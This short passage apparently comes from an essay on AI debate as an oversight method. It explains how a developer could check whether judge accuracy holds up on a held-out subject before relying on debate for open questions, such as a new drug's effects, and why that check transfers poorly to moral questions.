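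It is harder to tell whether the known questions resemble the open ones. The developer can test this by pretending not to know the answers in one subject. For example, she could breed debaters on mathematics, law and medicine together, but decide when to stop by looking only at judge accuracy in mathematics and law. She then checks whether accuracy in medicine also held up until that point. If this works for several subjects in turn, she has some reason to rely on the same method for similar open questions, such as the likely effects of a new drug. She has much less reason to rely on it for a question about what rich countries owe to poor people abroad, because no subject with an answer key is much like it.
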